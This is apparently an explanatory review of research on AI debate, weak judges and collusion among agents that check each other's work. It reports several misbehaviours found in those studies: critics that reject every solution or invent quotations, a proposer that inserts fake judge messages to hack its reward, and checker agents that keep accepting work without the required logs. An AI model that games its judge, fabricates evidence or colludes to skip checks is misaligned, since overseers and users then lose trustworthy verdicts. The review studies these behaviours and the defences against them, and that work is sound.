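| Model | Maths, ordinary debate | Maths, with controllers | Other questions, ordinary debate | Other questions, with controllers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65.3% | 72.3% | 65.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.3% | 62.6% | 61.7% | 68.3% |
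| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 51.1% | 58.4% | 72.0% | 78.7% |

With Qwen, ordinary debate did no better than a simple vote in maths and did worse on the other questions. The controllers beat both, as well as a vote on 16 separate answers, which scored 66.6% in maths and 66.9% on the other questions. With Qwen, they used about two thirds less text than ordinary debate, and with Claude about a quarter less. Removing the controller that chose peers reduced performance the most, so most of the gain probably came from limiting what models read.

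Ye's team instead rewards its controller for the effect of each message. The controller gains 2 points if a message turns the listener's wrong answer right, and loses 2 if it turns a right answer wrong. If the listener was already right and stays right, the controller earns 1 point for blocking the message and *k* points for letting it through. If the listener stays wrong, the controller loses half a point in a group of three, whether or not it blocks the message. The controller also gets credit for later results that its decisions influence, and results in later rounds count for more.

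This reward directly penalises changes from right to wrong answers, which a promised payoff failed to prevent, but its measured benefit is small. Compared with full debate, the controller raised accuracy from 65.7% to 68.2% in hard maths, from 67.5% to 68.7% in science and from 63.7% to 66.3% on exam questions, where voting on many answers did practically as well, at 66.2%. Ye and colleagues say their method ends the argument over whether debate is worthwhile, but 100 questions per task are too few to support that conclusion.

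The controller also blocked few messages. In the main setting, *k* was 1, so letting a harmless message through earned the same reward as blocking it. In a later maths test with Grok 4.3 in place of Grok 4.1, the controller kept about 16 of the 18 possible links between answers and scored 65.2%, compared with 62.2% for full debate. Blocking messages can protect a model from bad arguments, but it also blocks good ones. When *k* was 0, the controller kept only nine links, and accuracy fell to 59.5%.

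The shared reward produced larger gains, but this doesn't show that it is better, because the two methods used different models and questions, and Wu's team also controlled randomness. Both methods need training questions with known answers. In the Grok 4.3 test, Ye's controller scored 63.3% before training and random blocking scored 63.8%, so training on the reward added only one or two percentage points, less than the variation between runs.

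## Should AI debaters before a judge compete or cooperate?

AI models that debate before a judge usually receive zero-sum rewards, so one debater gains exactly what the other loses. Like other relative rewards, this gives them a reason to withhold facts from each other. But each debater is trying to convince the judge, so it also has a reason to reveal any fact that its opponent would benefit from hiding.

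### How competition brings out facts

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models through debate so that people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge picks the debater that gave the most true and useful information. Both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one.

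"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice says that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each mentions a fact that the other would leave out. If a fact raises the chance that the judge picks Alice from 0.4 to 0.7, it lowers Bob's chance by the same 0.3, so one of them always wants the judge to hear a fact that would affect the decision.

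Competition brings a fact to the judge only if the debater that benefits from it knows it or can find it. In a hidden profile task, the only agent that holds a fact may be the one whose case it hurts, and competition then gives that agent a reason to stay silent. The problem is smaller when the debaters are copies of one model reading the same material.

Debate can also settle questions too large for the judge to check. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million. She must also give the number in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one half is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and after about 20 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, a judge with limited computing time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of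 problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

The original argument assumes that the honest debater can do an enormous amount of computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed versions of debate in which the honest debater needs far fewer steps, even against a dishonest debater that can use exponentially many.

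Irving and colleagues tested debate with a judge that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, it picked the honest debater's answer 88.9% of the time. The liar had to name its false digit in advance, and without that rule the figure fell to 74.4%. Random pixels are a weak comparison, since a single honest helper could also have chosen informative ones. The argument for adding an opponent is that nobody knows beforehand whether the helper is honest.

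### What the judge has to do

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. This holds only if the judge understands the last step of the argument, accepts it even when it contradicts a prior belief, and treats one exposed flaw in a debater's case as decisive. People may still be swayed by that debater's other points.

Some of the evidence must also be impossible to fake. The debaters in the digit experiment couldn't lie about a pixel, but a debate about a coin toss is useless if nobody shows the judge how the coin landed.

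Judges that only name a winner also encourage misleading arguments. A losing debater risks little by trying one, just as a Go player who is behind starts risky fights. Irving and colleagues suggest that graded scores could discourage this, but such scores require more from the judge.

### Why an employer might pay advocates

The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole gave a different argument for competition in *Advocates* (1999). If an employer can base pay only on the final decision, hiring two people to argue opposite sides may cost less than hiring a neutral investigator.

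Suppose an employer is considering two opposite changes to a policy. It makes a change only if it has evidence for that change and none for the other. Searching for evidence for each change costs 1 and succeeds 40% of the time. One investigator can do both searches and receives a bonus if the policy changes. Searching for evidence for one change gives the investigator a 40% chance of the bonus. Searching for both raises this only to 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%, because evidence for one change can cancel evidence for the other. The second search costs 1 and adds 8 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 12.5 to make it worthwhile. With a bonus of 12.5, the employer pays 6 on average for work that costs 2.

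An advocate who earns a bonus only if their own side wins has a 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% chance of earning it after searching, and no chance without searching. A bonus of about 4.2 is enough to make searching worthwhile, so two advocates together cost the employer 2 on average.

The employer wouldn't need advocates if it could pay for each piece of evidence directly. Advocates also have a reason to hide evidence that favours the other side, so the employer still depends on the opposing advocate to find it. For AI debaters, the argument matters only if searching uses up something they need, such as part of a limited number of words.

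### The case for cooperation

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue that competition encourages debaters to mislead the judge. They propose an alternative called Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate, or ColMAD, and compare three kinds of debate in a mathematical model:

| Type of debate | What a debater gains from | What the judge can use |
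|---|---|---|
| Competitive | The judge choosing its answer | Everything both debaters wrote |
| Consensus-seeking | Agreement with the other debater | Only what both accept |
| Collaborative | Giving information about the right answer | Everything both debaters wrote |

The judge in the model starts with some odds that answer 1 is right rather than answer 2. Each message multiplies those odds by

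*P*(message | answer 1 is right) / *P*(message | answer 2 is right).

If competing debaters write equally confident arguments whichever answer is right, this ratio is 1 and the judge learns nothing. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. The judge has no reason to listen to empty arguments, so the debaters have no reason to write better ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that competition can't guarantee any improvement over the judge's starting accuracy.

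A consensus-seeking debate loses information in a different way, by discarding disagreements that might have changed the judge's mind. A collaborative debate rewards the debaters for adding information, so the judge does at least as well as without the debate.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

This ranking arises partly because the model scores competitive debate by its worst equilibrium and the other two types by their best. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that competitive debate can also have informative equilibria, which would fit earlier experiments where it helped. Their proof that collaboration beats consensus-seeking also assumes that debaters write the same messages under both rewards, although the rewards are supposed to change what they write.

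Babbling also requires that a debater can make the same arguments whether or not they are true. Suppose a judge gives answer 1 a probability of 0.6. The debater defending it can find a supporting quotation 60% of the time if the answer is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong, and software rejects invented quotations. A debater that wants to win will show any quotation it finds. The judge's odds then rise from 1.5 to 9, a probability of 90%. If no quotation appears, the odds fall to 1.5 × 0.4/0.9 = 0.67, so the judge switches to answer 2. Overall, the judge is right

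0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 72%

of the time, instead of 60% without the debate. Competition is informative here because the truth affects which arguments a debater can make.

ColMAD uses a similar check. Its debaters must quote their evidence, and software looks for an exact match. They also look for weaknesses in their own claims, state their confidence, add points the other has missed and accept the other's correct points. When their initial answers agree, they skip the debate. These are instructions in a prompt, so the debaters aren't rewarded for information, whereas the model assumes such a reward.

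### What collaboration achieved

Chen and colleagues tested the three types of debate on finding errors in answers written by GPT-4. They used the F2 score, which combines recall (the share of errors that a system catches) with precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) and gives more weight to recall. The table gives averages over ten runs, and the first model in each pair was also the judge:

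| Debaters | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Collaboration beat competition by 12 to 37 points, but it beat consensus-seeking by less than three points and didn't always beat the better model working alone. In the debate transcripts, Chen and colleagues found that competing debaters often misrepresented the task or made overconfident claims.

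The choice of score exaggerates the gap. In a task that involved finding errors in generated maths problems, the published scores for GPT-4o mini with Llama, from a separate single run, imply that collaborative debate caught all the errors and competitive debate caught 64%. The share of reports that were false alarms was similar, at 36% for collaborative debate and 33% for competitive debate. Collaboration seems to have made the judge report errors much more often without making its reports more reliable. If 60% of the answers contained errors, a system that flagged every answer would score 88.

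The competing debaters also had to argue opposite sides of every case, even when they initially agreed. Irving and colleagues' proposal avoids this by letting debaters choose their answers. Chen and colleagues tried skipping the debate when the initial answers agreed, which improved the results of competition, but collaboration still did better. Their results are therefore good evidence against telling untrained models to win an argument from an assigned side, but they don't show what models would learn from a zero-sum reward.

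### Adding a critic for a weak judge

A judge's verdicts can also serve as reward labels, the scores that determine which answers training reinforces. A judge that accepts wrong answers would then teach the model to make more mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests whether a critic helps a weaker judge label answers correctly. A strong model proposes a solution, and a critic running on the same model decides whether to agree and explains why. Because the critic is free to agree, this setup is closer to cooperation than to a zero-sum contest.

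The table combines their results with the maths tests they added in June 2026 in *When does debate help a weak judge?* The score averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that accepts every solution scores badly.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Proposer also defends it | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
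| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
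| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

The critic helped judges from the three stronger pairs, mainly by making them reject wrong solutions. Almost all of the benefit came from its opening statement. In maths, debate did better than having a proposer defend its own solution partly because that one-sided defence misled the judge so badly.

According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. On code, the gpt-oss judge did some of its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Even the judges that benefited seem to have relied heavily on the critic. With Qwen3.5-122B as the critic, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong, although the critic's mistakes were probably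 on harder questions.

They also tried having two models each propose a solution and judging each model only on the quality of its own answer. They soon abandoned this because the debaters had no reason to engage with each other. A zero-sum reward gives a debater a reason to look for its opponent's mistakes, which an individual accuracy reward does not.

### Training debaters to win

A critic trained to win can mislead a judge that trusts it. However, the earlier paper *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that training debaters to win made the judge more accurate on reading-comprehension questions. Those debaters argued for assigned answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate improves a model's own answers.

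In *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) let the model choose its answer. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to propose and criticise solutions to competition maths problems, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The critic spoke last and was rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one.

The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In the longer version of the debate, it first agreed with the proposer and then attacked in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same thing happened more slowly with a stronger judge.

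Even so, the proposer's solutions became more accurate, and with the weak judge they improved more than without a critic. This is possible because the proposer's reward for being right depends on a difference:

*P*(judge rejects a wrong solution) − *P*(judge rejects a right one).

If a harsh critic makes the judge reject 95% of wrong solutions and 80% of right ones, a right solution still earns the proposer 0.15 more expected reward than a wrong one. The judge no longer reliably identifies correct solutions, but training on its verdicts can still improve the proposer. Wells and colleagues illustrated this with one random seed per condition and put more effort into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the comparison without a critic, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

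In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (August 2026) reported better results with more capable models. Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting errors in how a program or judge awards it. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on hard maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the proposer, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

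Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert fake messages from the judge or an opponent. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the proposer kept its accuracy.

| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
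| Judge with a competing critic | 74.7% |
| Checking against the correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers, a gain of only two percentage points. Avoiding the later decline matters more in practice, because developers who lack the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

The critic was not honest either. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, so Kenton's team penalised critiques over a limit of 50 to 150 words. They think debaters trained without such restrictions will probably exploit the judge by default. But a limit also prevents a critic from properly explaining a subtle error.

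Prompting the critic to be honest didn't help. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned from the zero-sum reward to object anyway, and ended up behaving like critics told to argue against every solution. Proposers also learned from the reward to give right answers when their prompts told them to give wrong ones. Training on a competitive reward might therefore override ColMAD's instructions to cooperate.

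Extra rounds of debate were more useful in training than in Elasky and colleagues' tests of untrained debaters. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, critics began inventing quotations, but letting the proposer reply almost restored the accuracy reached with the normal judge. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* that extra rounds made judges harder to exploit.

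The two studies had different results on whether the critic needs training. Kenton's preliminary runs with fixed critics did no better than runs with no critic, while Gould's team gained about as much from a fixed critic as from an optimised one. Gould's method selects the best of many answers from existing models instead of changing their weights. This puts less pressure on the critic than training the proposer would, because a proposer that is still learning can find new ways around the critic.

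### People and AI models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) compared judges while keeping the debaters the same. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for assigned answers on unfamiliar topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Judges chose between the two answers before and after reading the debate.

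| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among these judges, only the gains for people and GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. People who instead questioned a single model defending one answer went from 51.3% to 48.8%, so hearing both sides seems to have mattered.

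The human result is modest. The percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 of 92 people, and 57.6% is only about one and a half standard errors better than guessing. The comparison with AI models is uneven, because most of the models could already answer correctly, which left little room for improvement. When prompts gave half of the AI judges false beliefs, their starting accuracy was closer to people's. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, so the study's title is too broad.

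Combining several people's judgements worked better. A vote weighted by each person's confidence was right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. Group discussion after the debate did not improve people's accuracy. Among copies of Claude Sonnet 4, requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

### Rewarding debaters for the truth

Chen and colleagues suggest rewarding debaters during training for how much their messages reveal about the right answer. To calculate that reward, developers need to know the answers to at least the training questions, but debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows.

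Kenton's team tried something similar on maths problems with known answers, rewarding a critic whenever the judge reached the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly. A critic trained to classify the solutions itself learned to do so reasonably well, so the hard part was convincing the judge. Rewarding critics for correct verdicts therefore still requires a judge that can recognise the truth.

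Developers who don't know the correct answers could reward both debaters when they appear honest. Irving and colleagues warn that the debaters might then agree on the same lie, since neither would gain by exposing it. A zero-sum reward requires only the judge's verdict and always gives one debater a reason to object.

Competition is the better choice for training when both debaters can find the relevant evidence and the judge can check the disputed point. But it rewards persuasion when a confident tone or a long critique sways the judge as much as pointing out a real error does. Cooperation suits untrained models that hold different pieces of the evidence, because an opponent can't reveal a fact it doesn't have.

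## When do agents that check each other's work collude?

Developers have agents check each other so that one agent's mistake doesn't reach the user. The check is of little use if the agents coordinate their verdicts. A shared reward is the obvious cause of coordination, but agents can also gain by coordinating when each is rewarded for its own accuracy. Checks can also fail without any coordination.

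### Two forecasters who split the difference

Suppose two agents estimate the probability that a program contains a bug. One believes it is 0.3 and the other believes it is 0.7. Under the quadratic rule, each agent loses the square of the difference between its forecast and the outcome (1 if there is a bug, 0 if there isn't). An agent acting alone does best under this rule by reporting the probability it believes.

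Whether or not there is a bug, the two agents lose a total of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 if both are honest and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 if both report 0.5.

Both agents benefit only if they share this gain of 0.08. If there is a bug, the agent that believed 0.3 lowers its loss by 0.24 by reporting 0.5, while the other agent's loss rises by 0.16. A transfer of 0.20 from the first to the second leaves each of them 0.04 better off. Without a transfer, each agent expects the deal to raise its own loss from 0.21 to 0.25. Each could also break the deal by secretly reporting its real belief. A team reward that added the two scores would make the transfer unnecessary, but each agent would still be tempted to break the deal.

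Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, prove that forecasters who disagree about a yes-or-no event can guarantee themselves a joint gain under every strictly proper scoring rule. Under the quadratic rule, the gain grows with the square of the disagreement, so agents that believe 0.2 and 0.8 gain nine times as much as agents that believe 0.4 and 0.6. In a contest where each forecaster's reward is its own score minus the group's average, the whole group can't gain, but some of its members can still gain jointly at the expense of the rest. A go-between that collected everyone's forecasts and submitted an average on behalf of each forecaster could make a profit without knowing anything about the question.

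The harm depends on what the user does with the forecasts. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so a user who needs only the average loses nothing. A user who sends disputed programs to a human reviewer would see the two agents agree and send nothing. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, add that the user can't tell which forecaster is more accurate. They note that forecasters often discuss a question in small groups before reporting, which can improve forecasts but also gives them a chance to collude. Two agents that had exchanged evidence and both honestly come to believe 0.5 would submit the same reports as two that had colluded.

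### Payment rules that resist joint manipulation

A simple reward for right answers doesn't have this weakness. Suppose an agent earns one point if it gave the actual outcome a probability above one half. In the example, exactly one of the two agents earns the point, whatever happens. If they agree to favor the same outcome, they earn either two points or none, so they can't guarantee a gain. But this reward doesn't reveal how sure each agent is.

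Freeman and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general. If an agent's reward depends only on its own report and honesty is never worse than lying, only rules about as coarse as this one prevent agents from guaranteeing themselves a joint gain. Adding a payment to everyone based on the score of the median forecast gives agents some reason to report their exact beliefs. They also design a strictly proper rule that works if forecasts stay away from 0 and 1. But with five forecasters limited to between 0.1 and 0.9, it could require payments of many billions of dollars. Scaling the payments down would leave almost nothing at stake when the average forecast is near 0.5.

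Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, found a family of strictly proper rules that prevents guaranteed joint gains altogether, though Chun and Shachter had thought it unlikely that any such rule could. The simplest version, for two agents, gives each its own score minus the other's. The rewards always add up to zero, so the pair cannot gain by colluding, but each agent has a reason to withhold evidence from the other. In larger groups, the rule subtracts a multiple of the score that the others' average forecast would earn, which is 16 times that score for five agents.

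The rules for larger groups also include a correction term, which can reverse the incentive to withhold. Two agents can use it too. Let *q*ᴬ and *q*ᴮ be the probabilities that Alice and Bob gave to whatever actually happened. One version of the rule pays Alice

2 + 2(*q*ᴮ)² − 2(1 − *q*ᴬ)²,

and pays Bob the same with the letters swapped. Alice's own forecast affects only the last term, which is the quadratic rule again, so she does best to be honest. She also gains when Bob is better informed. A clue that moves his honest forecast from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2 raises her expected reward by 0.54.

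The two rewards add up to 4(*q*ᴬ + *q*ᴮ). Any change in the pair's forecasts that raises this total if there is a bug lowers it by the same amount if there isn't, so they can't guarantee a gain, but they can still gain on average. If both think a bug is 70% likely, honest forecasts earn them an expected total of 4.64, while claiming to be certain of a bug earns 5.60. Neyman and Roughgarden leave open whether a strictly proper rule for larger groups can also prevent gains on average.

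### Why a larger penalty may not reduce errors

Checking can also fail without any agreement between the agents. In the solver-auditor game of *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, the solver gains *B* from doing bad work, for instance by giving a plausible guess instead of admitting it doesn't know. If the auditor catches the bad work, the solver loses *L*. The auditor gains *C* for catching bad work, loses *F* for challenging good work and loses *K* for each check.

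If the auditor checks with probability *u*, the solver is indifferent between good and bad work when *uL* = *B*. If the solver does good work with probability *a*, the auditor is indifferent between checking and not checking when (1 − *a*)*C* − *aF* = *K*. In equilibrium both are indifferent, which gives

*a* = (*C* − *K*)/(*C* + *F*) and *u* = *B*/*L*.

The solver's error rate therefore depends only on the auditor's rewards, and how often the auditor checks depends only on the solver's rewards. In the table's first row, *B* is 0.3, *L* is 1, *C* is 1, *F* is 0.2 and *K* is 0.1. The last column assumes that a check always finds bad work.

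| Rewards | Solver does bad work | Auditor checks | Bad work that nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 25% | 30% | 17.5% |
| Solver's penalty *L* raised to 3 | 25% | 10% | 22.5% |
| Auditor's reward *C* raised to 2 | 14% | 30% | 9.5% |

Tripling the solver's penalty doesn't reduce its errors, because the auditor checks less often. As a result, more bad work gets through. Doubling the auditor's reward for catching bad work nearly halves the errors, because the auditor stays willing to check even when bad work is rarer.

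Agents in training may never settle at this equilibrium. A larger penalty could reduce errors only until the auditor learned that checking was rarely worthwhile and the solver learned that the auditor had stopped checking. The paper therefore proposes changing the rewards as the agents adapt.

A larger penalty also makes collusion more tempting if the agents can do each other favours. A solver that loses 3 when caught would offer favours worth up to 3 for the auditor's silence, while an auditor that earns 1 for a catch gives up less than 1 by staying silent. In 1974, the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed a remedy for human law enforcement: paying enforcers enough that they wouldn't gain by colluding.

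The paper's coding experiment used the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for both roles. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor could write a test meant to expose a bug. After each of 80 rounds of training, a controller chose the next set of rewards from eight options, according to how well the agents did on separate problems. The table shows how often the solver submitted a wrong program, which the paper counts as a hallucination:

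| Training | Wrong programs, as a share of all attempts and refusals |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Solver and auditor, simple fixed reward for correctness | 60.8% |
| Solver and auditor, more detailed fixed rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, changing rewards | 28.6% |

The reported 52% fall compares the last two rows. On another set of 400 programming tasks, the model trained with changing rewards submitted wrong programs 57% of the time, compared with 84% under the simple fixed reward, a relative fall of 32%. But it also refused more tasks and solved fewer overall. When it did answer, its programs were more likely to be right, perhaps partly because it skipped harder problems. With only one training run per method, the size of the benefit is uncertain. The experiment supports changing the rewards during training, but it doesn't show whether this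 prevents collusion.

### Checkers that stopped asking for evidence

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, October 2026) studied pairs of agents that check each other's work, using GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In each episode, both agents looked for bugs in a piece of code, exchanged short messages and then accepted or rejected each other's work. They were allowed to accept only if they had received the complete log of the other agent's checks. The logs were at least 2,000 characters long and messages were limited to 200, so the agents could follow the rule only by always rejecting.

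The reward gave agents a reason to break the rule. An agent earned 10 points for an accurate verdict on whether the other agent had done its task correctly. Most of the work was sound, so accepting it usually earned more points than rejecting it. This was an individual accuracy reward, since an agent's points didn't depend on the verdict it received from the other agent.

Cahyono waited until a pair had accepted each other's work in two episodes, saved the conversation and then continued it under different conditions. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted without the full log, for 15 pairs per model:

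| Condition | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops and agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Separate pairs that never had a reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reward was therefore needed to start the behaviour but not to sustain it. The models' weights never changed, so the behaviour depended on the record of earlier episodes that each agent could read. Deleting only the agents' past messages to each other ended the behaviour in GPT-6 Luna and reduced it to 45% in Gemini, but had no effect on DeepSeek.

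It also ended when Cahyono lifted the limit on message length. The agents could then send complete logs, and the experimenter made one agent's work faulty to see whether the other would notice. Agents that had been accepting work without the logs were still able and willing to check it. Across the three models, they accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces, while agents without a memory of earlier episodes accepted none.

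These rates may overstate how persistent the behaviour is, because Cahyono continued only with pairs that had started accepting within ten episodes. The agents also kept a full transcript, and agents that store summaries instead might behave differently.

### Is "collusion" the right word?

Most of these pairs don't clearly meet the earlier definition of collusion, which requires coordination against the designer's purpose. Accepting raised an agent's own expected reward whatever its partner did, so the agents didn't need to coordinate. The agents made an explicit agreement first in only 5 of the 15 Gemini pairs, 4 of the DeepSeek pairs and none of the GPT-6 Luna pairs.

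After one member of each pair was replaced and the reward had stopped, the remaining agent still accepted work without the log in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6 Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini, although its new partner never did. An arrangement between two agents should end when one of them leaves, so this looks more like a habit that each agent had acquired separately.

The designer's purpose is also unclear, since the rule required rejection while the reward favoured acceptance. Cahyono calls the original behaviour a reasonable adaptation to a rule that nobody could follow, and thinks the problem is that the behaviour persisted. "Shared rule-breaking" would be a more accurate name than "collusion", though a user who relies on the checks is no better protected if the agents broke the rule separately.

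A reward for having one's own work accepted would make collusion in the strict sense worthwhile. Suppose both agents have done faulty work. Each earns 1 point if the other accepts its work and 0.4 for correctly rejecting the other's. The table shows the rewards to agents 1 and 2 when each keeps its own points, and when both receive the total:

| Verdicts on faulty work | Each keeps its own points | Both receive the total |
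|---|---|---|
| Both reject | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| Agent 1 rejects, agent 2 accepts | 1.4, 0 | 1.4, 1.4 |
| Both accept | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

With separate rewards, both agents gain if they accept each other's work, but each does better still by rejecting, whatever the other does. To collude, they would need to trust each other or expect to work together again. With a team reward, accepting is best for each agent even if they have no agreement to collude. The problem comes from rewarding acceptance, not from sharing the reward. If the team earned points only for work that later proved correct, it would gain nothing by accepting faulty work.

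### Linking one agent's reward to another's behaviour

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) examines how a designer could use one AI agent to discipline another without knowing their preferences. In one of the paper's models, two agents know the right answer, but each wants to report something else. The designer makes both agents' rewards depend on the difference between their answers.

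The simplest case is a pair with equal and opposite biases. Suppose one agent wants to report 2 more than the right answer, the other wants to report 2 less, and each loses the square of its distance from the answer it prefers. With no other penalty, both are off by 2. If each also loses 4.5 times the square of the difference between their answers, both are off by only 0.2. A larger penalty for disagreeing would reduce the error further.

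This works because the agents' biases cancel out. If both agents are biased toward reporting 2 too high, they already agree and the penalty changes nothing. Copies of one model may well share a bias. The method of Bergemann and colleagues can handle biases of unequal size, but only if the biases are opposed and the designer knows how one agent's bias depends on the other's. In the example, a user who needed a single number could get exactly the right one by averaging the answers the agents give without the linked reward. The linked reward is more useful when each agent acts on its own answer.

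In another model, a weak monitor oversees a more capable actor. The right action is a number anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the actor sees it. The monitor can't do the task but knows how biased the actor is, perhaps from reading its reasoning. The monitor also has a bias of its own. The table applies their formulas to a monitor that wants the action to be 0.1 too high, and shows the user's average squared error:

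| What the monitor can do | Actor has no bias | Actor wants 0.3 too much |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the actor or impose a fixed action | 0 | 0.090 |
| Limit which actions the actor may take | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Set the actor's reward freely | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Giving the monitor more power protects the user from a badly biased actor, but it also lets the monitor steer a good actor towards its own preference. Bergemann and colleagues solve this by letting the monitor choose only from a fixed menu of rewards, one for each bias it might report. If the monitor reports the actor's bias honestly, the matching reward cancels that bias exactly.

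The menu also deters false reports. Suppose the monitor says that the actor's bias is 0.2 when it is 0.3. The actor keeps a bias of 0.1, as the monitor would like, but in a tenth of cases the reward also leads it to take an extreme action, such as 1.8. The monitor's average loss then rises from 0.010 to 0.056, so it does better by reporting honestly. The designer needs to know only the largest bias the monitor could have.

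The proof assumes that the monitor reads the actor's bias perfectly and cares about how the task turns out. It covers what each agent would do on its own, but not side agreements between the two. Bergemann and colleagues haven't tested these rewards on language models.

### Rules borrowed from human cartels

Governments have long experience of breaking up collusion among people and companies. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts the methods into five groups: penalties, rewards for confessing or reporting, monitoring and audits, changes to the rules of a market, and governance measures such as rotating staff. It then proposes an equivalent of each for AI agents.

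Cahyono's experiments test some of these ideas, though only on rule-breaking that may not have been collusion. An unexplained 10-point penalty for each acceptance without the full log had no clear effect. When a message also named the violation, mutual acceptance fell to 19% for GPT-6 Luna, but only to 82% for DeepSeek and 86% for Gemini. A penalty seems to work better when the agent knows what it is for, but even then it may not be enough.

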